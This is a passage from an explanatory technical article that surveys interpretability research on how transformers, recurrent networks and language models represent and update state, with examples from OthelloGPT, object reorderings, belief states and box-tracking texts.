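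This would partly solve the puzzle. Each position would compute a first estimate of its own flips, later positions would read many of those estimates at once, and further layers would correct the errors. The network would then be using changes without applying them one at a time. The editing experiment could not have detected this use of the flips, because it measured only the next prediction and not the colours computed after later moves.

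### Neurons that turn discs over

The best-documented neuron involved in flipping is number 421 in layer 1. Cao and colleagues describe it as firing after a flanking move and flipping the opponent's discs in the board representation. A detailed case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, found instead that the neuron fires when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, whether or not the move has trapped anything in that column. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". (D4 is a centre square, so it is always occupied.)

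This matters whenever a move on A4 captures discs along some other line. In 13 of the 50 games studied, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "yours" after the move on A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, both were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. Later layers correct the mistake, usually by layer 3 or 4.

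The study also traced how an empty B4 keeps neuron 421 inactive. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry forward the information that someone has played on B4. Without that signal, a neuron in layer 0 fires and suppresses neuron 421. The whole mechanism accounts for only 20 to 25 percent of the shift in one square's colour at one move, and the study conjectures that the network computes the board from a great many rules of this kind. Neuron 421 uses an event and a small part of the old state to estimate the new state, rather than detecting flips.

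The neuron behind Maar's example, number 1411 in layer 1, comes closer to one. Its weights suggest that it fires when a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 traps a diagonal line that ends at C2. Its output moves the activations along both the "D3 is flipped" and "D3 is yours" directions. If many neurons do this, the two directions will be hard to separate with any edit.

Maar tested whether neurons like this carry out flips in general. He defined each rule by the disc at the far end of the line, the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip. He assigned neurons to rules by how much more they fired when a rule applied, then replaced the activity of all other neurons in the layer with its average. If the assigned neurons carry out the flips, the probe should still detect the right ones. In the early layers, it did no better than when he averaged out every neuron. It did better only in later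 layers, where so many neurons had been assigned to rules that few were averaged out. Maar says his code may have had a bug, but taken at face value, the result is evidence against the idea that a few neurons handle each kind of flip.

Singh and colleagues searched for rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions. These are chosen from 320 possible questions about the contents of each square, the latest move and which discs it flipped. The trees were trained on 6,000 games. In layer 5, they explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

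They tested the rules by switching off neurons. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to it. On the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76 percent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions, but the network can evidently make most of them without these neurons.

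The neurons that fit simple rules mostly concern legal moves, because they are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network works out legality from the board. Singh and colleagues give one example about flips. They ranked neurons by how exclusively they fire when the disc on G2 has just flipped. Of the top four, two output "G2 is theirs", and the other two do other things related to G2. So some neurons follow a change closely, and part of their output is the resulting state. However, a decision tree that includes a question about the flip does not show that the neuron reads a "flipped" direction, because the flip may sum up a pattern of discs that would otherwise take more than four questions to describe.

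### One set of colours for 64 squares

An ordinary board probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents, and says nothing about how they are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to share them. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for colour c on square s is

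score = rₛᵀ B f꜀

With 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each colour, this probe reached 99 percent accuracy using 57.5 percent of the parameters of the ordinary one. The ordinary probe, compressed to the same size by a standard method, reached only 85 percent. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54 percent of the variance in how similar their vectors were. They explained 24 percent for a probe trained on artificial activations, which were made by adding random vectors for the contents of the same boards.

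One of the two colour dimensions separates empty from occupied, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". Lee and colleagues changed a disc from "mine" to "yours" by adding the square's vector combined with the difference between the two colour vectors. These edits brought the network's errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once.

Lee and colleagues studied only the board and trained no probe for flips, but their method would test the overlap well. A probe of this kind should need a third colour dimension to read "flipped" if it is separate from the board, while two will do nearly as well if it lies mostly along the line from "mine" to "yours". The test would show how the directions are arranged but not how the network uses them, because Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes with squares and colours in this way.

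### Why predicting moves would favour flips

The example row showed that a network can't predict legal moves reliably from the placed discs alone. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide evidence that the flipping rule shapes what a network encodes. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant with the same starting position and the same rule for legal moves. In the variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same list of moves can therefore produce two different boards, which allow different next moves.

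The network used almost the same directions for "empty" in both games. Its directions for "mine" and "yours" differed more between the games on squares where the games more often disagree about the colour. By the last layer, the frequency of disagreement explained 95 percent of the variation in this difference. The feed-forward part of layer 4 wrote a strong signal on squares where the two games implied different colours and almost none elsewhere. When Chawla and colleagues disabled this part and the two components of layer 5 that carry its signal onward, the probability the network gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

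Tracking flips probably becomes less useful as the board fills up, because more of the remaining empty squares are legal anyway. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Their board probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. The network still uses the board at that stage, since board edits after move 30 left only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without them.

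All of this explains why a network would encode the *effect* of flips on the colours, but not why it would separately record which discs just flipped. If two games reach the same board with the same player to move, the same moves are legal, whichever discs flipped last. So training rewards this record only indirectly, if it helps the network compute the colours at this or later positions. Otherwise, the record could be a by-product of representing the old board alongside the new one, or of neurons that write the new colour only when a disc flips.

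To separate these possibilities, a researcher could subtract from the "flipped" direction the part that lies along "yours", remove the remaining direction at earlier moves only, and read the colours several moves later. If Maar's account is right, discs that flipped at those earlier moves should often come out with the wrong colour, whereas the colours should hardly change if the record is a by-product.

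## Networks that combine changes instead of updating a state

Maar's account explains only part of how an eight-layer network tracks sixty Othello moves. The problem is hard to study in Othello because a move's transition map must specify a result for every possible board. By contrast, the map of a swap, such as "exchange the objects in places 1 and 2", is just a reordering, and combining two reorderings gives another reordering.

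### Eight swaps in three layers

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and eight swaps follow. Each map can be written as the order it produces from ABC. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 is written BAC, and moving the last object to the front is written CAB. Combining two maps means applying the first to ABC and the second to the result. CAB followed by CAB is BCA, because moving the last object of CAB to the front gives BCA.

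A network with one position per swap could fill in this table from top to bottom:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places swapped | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Input | BAC | ACB | CBA | BAC | ACB | ACB | CBA | ACB |
| Layer 1 | BAC | BCA | BCA | BCA | BCA | ABC | BCA | CAB |
| Layer 2 | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CAB | BCA | CAB | CAB |
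| Layer 3 | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA | CAB | BAC | BCA |

In layer 1, each position fetches the map from the position before it and combines it with its own, so position 8 holds the joint effect of swaps 7 and 8. In layer 2, each position fetches the map from two places back. Position 8 gets the map for swaps 5 and 6, which cancel out, and combines it with its own to form the map for swaps 5 to 8. In layer 3, position 8 fetches the map for swaps 1 to 4 from four places back, and the combined map gives the answer, BCA. Positions near the start, with nothing further back to fetch, keep the map they have.

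After layer l, position t holds

h_{t,l} = a_{t−2^l+1} … a_t

Here a_t is the map of swap t, the maps apply from left to right, and the product starts at a_1 if the formula gives an index below 1. For t = 8 and l = 3, the product starts at index 8 − 8 + 1 = 1 and covers all 8 swaps. The number of swaps a product can cover doubles with every layer, so three layers are enough for 8 swaps and seven are enough for 100.

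If a network updated the order one swap at a time, layer 1 would represent the order after swap 2, layer 2 would represent the order after swap 3, and so on. The network would need 7 layers for 8 swaps and 99 layers for 100 swaps.

Because the objects start as ABC, the bottom row of the table also lists the order after each swap. The network ends up with all eight states, but it computes most of them in parallel. The answer at position 8 depends on the orders after swaps 1, 2 and 4, but not on those after swaps 3, 5, 6 and 7. This network differs from one that updates a state because it has entries such as the CAB at position 8 in layer 2. That entry represents what swaps 5 to 8 would do to any order, not the order of the objects at a particular moment.

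### How far the shortcut goes

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proved that a transformer can simulate any machine with finitely many states in this way, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. Each map has to give a destination for every state, so the vectors grow in proportion to the number of states, and the feed-forward layers in proportion to its square. This is manageable for the six orders of three objects, but Othello has too many possible boards for the general construction to be practical, unless the maps have a more compact form.

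A network can simulate many machines with even fewer layers. To tell whether a switch, initially off, is on after a thousand presses, it can count the presses in one attention step and check whether the total is odd. The paper proves that a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length if the machine belongs to a large class it calls solvable, which includes reorderings of three objects. For reorderings of five objects, which are not in this class, a fixed number of layers (at a reasonable width and precision) is not enough unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

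These are proofs about what some setting of the weights could do. The paper also reports training transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, with sequences of 100 events. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. A network with at most 16 layers cannot process 100 events by making one update per layer, but the paper does not claim that the trained networks use the methods in the proofs.

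### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li, Guo and Andreas investigated which algorithm trained networks use. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, on sequences of 100 reorderings of either three or five objects. The reorderings could be of any kind, not only swaps, and the model had to give the current order after each one.

They worked out what results patching and probing should give for each of four algorithms. For patching, they took a sequence, changed only its first reordering, and ran the model on both versions. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered run, at one layer and at every position up to some point, and measured how much this restored the original answer. In the worked example, the information about the first reordering that matters for the answer is at position 1 in the input, position 2 after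 layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3, so the copied stretch has to double in length with each layer to restore the answer.

| Algorithm | Stretch needed to restore the answer | Sequence length at which a probe can read the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one update per layer | one position longer per layer | one longer per layer |
| Parallel: everything in a fixed number of layers | jumps from the start to the whole sequence | jumps to the full length |
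| Associative: neighbouring products | doubles | doubles |
| Parity-associative: parity in parallel, the rest by products | doubles or jumps, depending on parity | doubles, with parity readable early |

The last algorithm starts with parity. A reordering is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The network can find the parity of the current order by counting the odd reorderings so far, much like counting presses of the switch. With three objects, this narrows six possible orders to three, and the network then works out which of them is correct by combining neighbouring reorderings in pairs.

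Every trained model examined in detail resembled either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and the patching and probing results always agreed on which one. None looked sequential or fully parallel, although a parallel method would have worked for three objects.

In the parity-associative models, from roughly the second layer onward, a probe gave the correct order of three objects a probability of about one third, as expected if it could recover only the parity. Some attention heads in these models also concentrated on odd reorderings. One did so at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative model for three objects exceeded 3.3 percent. Patching showed the doubling pattern when the original and altered answers had the same parity, and the jump when their parities differed.

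Changing only the order of the training examples was sometimes enough to change which of the two algorithms a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had first been trained as language models, and towards the parity version if they had not. Training on parity alone beforehand pushed models of either kind towards the parity version.

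### Products or lists?

Li, Guo and Andreas call their signatures "necessary, but not sufficient", and a different algorithm could produce the same ones. Suppose each position gathered the raw reorderings into a list that doubled in length with every layer, and multiplied them only when the list reached back to the start. Information about the first reordering would take the same route through the network, so patching would give the same result. The current order would also become readable at the same layers. But this network would store events rather than the transition maps that the associative algorithm stores.

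A probe for the intermediate products could help distinguish the two, but they trained probes only for the current order and its parity. In their other tests, they could delete progressively longer stretches before the final position in later layers without affecting the answer, and attention in the associative models formed a rough tree that reached further back with each layer. Both results are good evidence about where information goes, but they don't show what form it is in when it gets there.

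Long lists would be hard to fit into one vector, so products are the more likely explanation for the later layers. The explanation is much less clear for lists of two or four reorderings. One could test this by replacing the activations at position 8 in layer 2 with those from a sequence whose last four reorderings differ from the original's but have the same product. If the network stores the product, the answer should stay the same. If it stores the list, the two activation vectors should differ, and a probe should be able to recover the individual reorderings.

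It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond models trained for the purpose. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1B did not reliably carry information about states and actions to the final token in a similar abstract task.

### Longer sequences

If each layer doubled the number of reorderings combined, twelve layers could cover 4,096. The fine-tuned models were nearly perfect only up to about the length they had trained on, far short of that, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The number of layers therefore can't be what limited them. They may never have learned to fetch a product from further back than training required.

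Associative models were generally accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative ones. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the order did, which suggests that the step combining the remaining information failed first. The difference appeared early. When Li, Guo and Andreas trained five models on gradually longer sequences, all five learned to handle 25 reorderings, but only those that used the associative algorithm generalized to 50.

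*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* found a similar weakness in the counting shortcut. Transformers that had learned to track a switch made mistakes when the number of presses was one they had rarely seen in training. The shortcut depends on the count, which the task doesn't require because the switch has only two states. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, made no mistakes on the same tests, and neither did a transformer trained to write out each state before computing the next.

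### Recurrent networks and the delta rule

An LSTM is a *recurrent* network, which applies the same update at every token to a vector or matrix that it carries forward. It takes a new step for each event, so the number of events it can process in sequence isn't limited by its number of layers. But the steps have to happen in order, which makes training slow.

Several newer recurrent designs keep their memory in a matrix S. For each token, the network computes an address vector k and a value vector v to store at that address. (The literature calls k a "key", which has nothing to do with the key in Box 1.) Park, Kim and Park (2026), in *Q-Delta*, review this family of designs. The simplest adds vkᵀ to the memory every time. A design called DeltaNet instead uses the *delta rule*:

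S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

The product S_{t−1}k_t is the value already stored at the address. The rule subtracts it from the new value and adds the difference at the same address. The number β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to add.

Take two objects and two boxes, with the cup in Box 1 and the coin in Box 2. Let the address of the cup be (1, 0), the address of the coin (0, 1), the value for Box 1 (1, 0) and the value for Box 2 (0, 1). The instruction is "Move the cup to Box 2", so k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The stored value is (1, 0), and the difference is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). With β = 1:

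| | Old memory: cup | Old memory: coin | Added: cup | Added: coin | New memory: cup | New memory: coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, S is the state, the pair (k, v) is the event, and the matrix added to S is the change, which moves the cup from Box 1 to Box 2. If the same instruction comes again, the stored value already equals v, so the difference is zero and S stays the same, as at step 4 of the three-box example. The simpler design, which only adds, would record the cup in both boxes. A real network learns its own addresses and values, and its memory may not match objects and boxes this neatly.

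Multiplying out the brackets gives the same rule in another form:

S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

This is a transition map, which gives the new memory for any old memory. Its terms k_t, v_t and β_t do not depend on the old memory. Designers therefore speed up training by cutting the sequence into chunks, computing the joint effect of each chunk in parallel, and carrying S only from one chunk to the next. This gives the same results as taking one step per token, so whether such a network's computation updates a state or combines maps depends partly on how it is run.

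Recurrent designs differ in how explicitly they represent the change. Mamba-2 shrinks the old memory and adds the new value without first looking up what is stored. Its write depends on the layer's current input and not on the layer's memory, so it is closer to a record of the event than of the change. In later layers, that input may already carry information about the past, which blurs the distinction. Park and colleagues' own variant subtracts a further term, based on the vector the network uses to read from its memory, so its write is no longer simply the new value minus the old.

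### Where the state becomes readable

One might expect recurrent networks and transformers to differ consistently in where they keep the state. Jiang (2026), in *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, tested this with four-layer networks of five types: transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTMs and GRUs (a relative of the LSTM). They learned to track the parity of a string of zeros and ones, the order of three objects, or how deeply nested the current position is in a string of brackets. These are the scores of linear probes for three of the five types, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

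| Task | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Order of objects | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Order of objects | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Order of objects | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
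| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Jiang describes this as a reversal. On parity and reordering, the state becomes readable suddenly in the last layer of the recurrent networks but gradually in the transformer. On brackets, it is readable at once in the transformer and later in the recurrent networks. The table clearly shows an effect of task, but the reversal between architectures is weaker than the title suggests. The transformer and Mamba have almost the same profile on reordering, and the transformer's layer 3 parity score ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across four training runs.

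The June 2026 version of the paper attributes the pattern to the difference between tasks with a running state and tasks with a stack, a list of open brackets that the network has to close in reverse order. However, the depth after each bracket depends only on the depth before it, so it is a running state too. A transformer can also compute the depth in one layer by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, which may fully explain its early success.

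A revised version contains a cleaner comparison. Jiang trained some networks to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others, on the same strings, to predict the depth. Probes for the bracket type scored 96.1 percent in layer 3 of the transformers trained on type and 54.3 percent in those trained on depth, where chance is 50 percent. For Mamba, the scores were 80.4 and 50.3 percent. Networks of the same design therefore encoded the part of the state they were trained to predict.

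Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained models and removed the probe's direction from one layer at a time. On brackets, a probe read the depth best in the last layer of both models, but removing its direction did more damage earlier:

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most damaging layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12th of 12 | 19% | 8th | 30% |
| Mamba-130M | 24th of 24 | 0.7% | 20th | 46% |

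The losses are measured as shares of the accuracy above chance. They varied a lot between the four training runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points at the layers with the largest losses. The first version reported that Mamba had no such sensitive layer. The revised version attributes that result to the edit, which was applied to different activations from the ones the probe had read.

A network may still use a layer's information when the loss is small. In Mamba's second-to-last layer, copying the whole activation vector at one position from another run shifted the output 98 percent of the way to that run's answer. The layer contained the state and the output depended on it, but the state was spread over more directions than the one the probe had found.

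Recurrence again helped with longer sequences. After training on 40-token sequences, the LSTMs were still perfect at 120 tokens on parity and reordering. Mamba scored 77 percent on parity and 48 percent on reordering, and the transformers scored 67 and 42 percent. On brackets, the LSTMs scored 62 percent, Mamba 52 percent and the transformers 37 percent. The GRUs beat Mamba on brackets by more than 21 points.

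### Belief states built from corrections

In all of these tasks, the events determine the state exactly. Often they are only evidence about it, and the best a network can do is to assign a probability to each possible state. This set of probabilities is a *belief state*. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied it with artificial sources whose hidden states they knew. If η is the row of probabilities before a token x, the row after it is

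η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another and producing x, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The division can wait until the end, so a network could multiply these matrices in neighbouring pairs, as with the swaps.

One of the sources, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token from this source, then fitted a linear map from the last layer's 64 activations to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal, including on inputs left out of the fitting. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point. For another source, no single layer contained the whole belief state, but all the layers together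 did. Many of that source's belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, so the last layer can make the prediction without distinguishing them.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, then examined how a one-layer transformer arrives at the belief state for Mess3. It neither updates the probabilities token by token nor multiplies matrices in pairs. Attention starts from the probabilities before any token and adds a separate correction for each token:

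belief ≈ prior + Σ_s [P(state now | token s) − prior]

In one of their settings, the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15 at every step, and each state produces its own characteristic token with probability 0.6. The prior for each state is 0.33. Seeing state A's token raises the probability of A by 0.27, to 0.60. The same token one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, because the hidden state may have changed since, and each further step back multiplies the increase by 0.55 again. Two such tokens in a row therefore give 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the exact probability is 0.73. After a long run of them, the sum approaches 0.93 but the exact probability levels off at 0.82, because another A token raises the probability less when A is already likely.

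Each correction depends on the token and its distance, not on the previous belief state. It is therefore an event's contribution, as in Mamba-2, rather than the change from one belief state to the next. The feed-forward part of the layer then transforms the sum into a close approximation of the exact belief state, though Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full description of how.

The evidence comes from small networks and one family of sources, and the predicted pattern after attention fits less well when tokens reveal more about the hidden state. But the account passed one demanding test. If the source moves to each of the other states with a probability above one third, a token's correction should change sign with every step back. A single head should fail to represent this because attention weights can't be negative. The one-head networks did perform worse, and adding a second head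 fixed the problem. The two heads pushed in opposite directions at alternate steps.

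## What language models keep when a text moves objects around

A model that learns to follow only reorderings, as Pythia did after fine-tuning, practically has to combine them. Ordinary text allows an easier method. A sentence that moves the key usually names it and gives its new place, so a reader can find the key using only the last sentence that mentions it.

Tang and colleagues tested whether language models work this way, using Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B (the last number in each name is billions of parameters). They adapted Kim and Schuster's box texts, with 100 possible objects and instructions to put, remove or move something. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The original descriptions had the same form, so a model could sometimes answer by finding the same words earlier and copying what came next. Tang and colleagues prevented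 this by writing "The apple is in Box 1" instead.

These models are old, and they are not good at the task. Excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of a box 12.6 percent of the time when one instruction had affected it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8 percent with no worked examples in the prompt and 91.3 percent with two, but the probing experiments used no worked examples. Several experiments therefore keep only texts that the model answered correctly, or at least began to answer correctly.

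The format may make language models look weaker than they are. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories that were more natural and asked where an object had ended up. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were right nearly every time, while people were right 75 to 79 percent of the time.

### One box or all of them

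Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the final word, "the", with one probe per object in each set. The *global* probes predict which box an object is in, if any. The *local* probes predict whether it is in the box that the question is about. The *mention* probes predict whether the text has mentioned it. In the three-box example, if the question after step 3 is "Box 2 contains the", the global probes should predict Box 2 for the key, Box 3 for the coin and no box for the cup. The local probes should be positive only for the key, and the mention probes should be positive for all three objects.

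Each text leaves out most of the 100 objects, so the scores that matter count only the objects that appear in it. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes scored below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for chance. The local probes came close to 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for chance, and the mention probes were also accurate. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

At the moment of answering, then, the network has the contents of one box and not the whole state. This is less surprising than it may sound, because at that word it needs only one box. It could still have kept a running state earlier in the text, at the end of each instruction. To check, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box numbers inside the instructions to read what each of those boxes now held:

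| Model and position | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an instruction | 29% | 13% | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an instruction | 51% | 15% | 0.23 |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 63% | 57% | 0.60 |

The instruction probes do badly, but they used only the last layer's output, which later positions can't read. Any running state that later positions rely on has to be present in an earlier layer, and it may have faded by the last one.

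A middle layer of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives a similar result, though. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* read its activations at the end of each sentence in simple stories where people walk between rooms and carry things. A small nonlinear probe identified a person's room only 50.9 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 98.7 percent when the decoder instead used each sentence's activations to update its earlier predictions. The activations therefore made recent changes easier to decode than the current state. The words alone would have been enough to decode those changes, since the same kind of decoder scored 98.5 percent on object locations with the current sentence's raw word vectors and 98.1 percent with the activations.

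The network could also process the instructions one by one at the final word, using a few layers for each. In the three-box example, Box 2 first holds the cup, then the cup and the key, then only the key, so successive layers should encode these contents in that order. Tang and colleagues trained probes for the earlier contents of the queried box and found no such order. These probes were less accurate than those for the final contents, and accuracy peaked at around the same layers for both, as expected if the probes for earlier contents only picked up the overlap between the old contents and the new. The models appear to gather everything relevant to the queried box at once.

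### Looking up what someone put in a box

A model doesn't need to update anything when an object is added if it treats the instruction as one more statement of where something is. Tang and colleagues patched attention heads to trace how CodeLlama-13B answers a question about a box after an instruction like "Put the watch into Box 1". Some heads at the final word attend to the box number in the question and pick up the position of the earlier phrase containing that number. Heads in later layers use this position to find the object and copy it.

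The model finds objects from the opening description in much the same way as objects added later. Both cases use many of the same attention heads at the final word, and the same directions encode the positions. But when a text described a box's contents and someone then put in more objects, CodeLlama-13B usually named only the original objects or only the added ones. It gave the full contents about 19 percent of the time.

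### The remove tag

This kind of lookup can't handle removal by itself, because the removed object still appears in the text next to the number of its old box. The model needs another mechanism to keep it from copying that object.

Tang and colleagues first compared a model's output logits for the same text with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". Logits are the scores a network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The extra sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's logit much less, so that object became less likely relative to the others. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the question was about a different box.

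They then looked for a signal that might cause it, which they call a *remove tag*. For every pair of a box and an object, they trained a probe to classify the object as not in the box, in the box, or removed. For the pair named in an instruction, the probes were accurate at the object's name and at the box number, especially around layers 5 to 10. The signal weakened at the box number as the text went on, but stayed roughly steady at the object's name. This is not yet strong evidence, because the word "Remove" comes just before the object and the probes may only be detecting that verb.

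Editing gave a clearer answer. They erased the probe's directions at one word in one layer and let the model continue. When they did this at the object's name in an early layer, the model named the removed object again and still named the other contents of the box. Erasing the same information at the box number did nothing. Nor did erasing it there in many layers at once, or pushing the activations from "removed" towards "in the box". So the model holds the tag in two places and uses only one of them. (For objects that someone has put in a box, the edit works best at the box number.)

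Removal affects every box because the model records it at the object's name. When the model reaches "cup" in "Remove the cup from Box 2", it has not yet read "Box 2", so a tag at that word can mark the cup as removed but can't depend on which box the instruction names. The tag then lowers the score of "cup" whichever box the question is about. This doesn't show up in the ordinary texts, because each object is in at most one box and a removed object is in none.

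The tags also don't build up into a record. Probes trained at later instructions to identify everything removed so far did little better than guessing. Each tag stays with the words of its own instruction and is there whether or not anything left the box, so it marks the *event* rather than the *change*.

### Three kinds of text that mislead the tag

If this account is right, the model should fail whenever the text includes a removal sentence for an object that is still in a box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. In the texts where it failed, they then erased the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence and counted how often the model now included the object. The repair figures are for the best single layer.

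| Case | Example | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object is not in the named box | The key is in Box 1. Remove the key from Box 3. What is in Box 1? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| The same kind of object is in two boxes | There is a key in Box 1 and another in Box 3. Remove the key from Box 3. What is in Box 1? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
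| Someone puts the object back | Remove the key from Box 1. Put the key in Box 2. What is in Box 2? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The examples are simplified. Like step 4 of the three-box example, the first row contains an instruction that changes nothing. A model that computed the change would leave the key where it is. CodeLlama-13B nearly always removes it, although a human reader might also assume "Box 3" was a mistake and remove the key. The second row doesn't have this ambiguity.

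CodeLlama-13B also leaves objects out for other reasons. In ordinary texts with a single removal, it missed about 17 percent of the objects it should have named, so a few of these failures would probably have happened without the tag, but the gap is still large. Because the predictions came from the model's internals before anyone had tested texts of this kind, they are good evidence for the tag in the 13B model.

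The account is incomplete for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never forgets an object that someone has put back, so a later "Put" must somehow outweigh the earlier tag. The 50 percent repair rate in that row means little because it is based on only about three texts (1 percent of 300). In the 13B model, the low repair rate for the same case suggests that erasing the tag isn't enough when the answer depends on the order of two instructions. Tang and colleagues also tried to find out how the tag reaches the answer. They patched the whole removal sentence to test whether it passes on a position, but the prediction changed as expected in only about 15 percent of cases.

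### A swap that waits for the question

Removal might be a special case, since it leaves nothing to look up. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies swaps instead. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text swaps the items in R and S, and the question is what Box R now contains. The study used two Gemma models (9 and 12 billion parameters) and two Llama models (3 and 8 billion).

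A model could update its record as soon as it reads the swap, so that R goes with the sock. It could also keep the original pairs and look up S when the question mentions R. The patching results favour the second method. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from where the text first mentioned it. When Oh and Demberg replaced the activations at the full stop after the swap with those from a text with different contents, the answer shifted for only one of the three boxes. The same replacement at the colon just before the answer shifted it for all three.

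They also found a small set of attention heads, 38 out of 672 in the 9B Gemma model, that reached 89 percent accuracy without the other heads, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of the same size. When they made one group of these heads attend to the same positions as in a second text, the model's answer shifted towards the object at the corresponding position in the first text. On this account, the model keeps the swap as a small transition map (R to S, S to R, T to T) and applies it to the name of the box in the question. With one swap, the model never has to combine two such maps, though the pattern held when they added a second, irrelevant swap.

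### A total carried by the last few items

Dai and Fan (2026) reached a different conclusion using a simpler task in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. A model reads a row of identical items separated by commas and says how many there are. Across 205 models, exact counting broke down at a median of 50 items, and no model counted exactly past 627 items.

Counting separates the state from the event unusually well because every item is the same event and makes the same change, adding one to the total. The last eight items in a long row are the same text as the last eight in a short row, and only the running total differs.

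Dai and Fan tested whether models carry that total forward by copying activations from one row to another. Suppose one row has 20 items and a donor row has 30. They copy the activations of the donor's last eight items into the last eight positions of the shorter row, then add five new items. The model should answer 25 if it recounts the text and 35 if it continues from the copied total. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave exactly the donor's total plus the new items in 10 of 13 test cases. gemma-4-26b, which needed activations from twelve items, did so in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 7 of 18.

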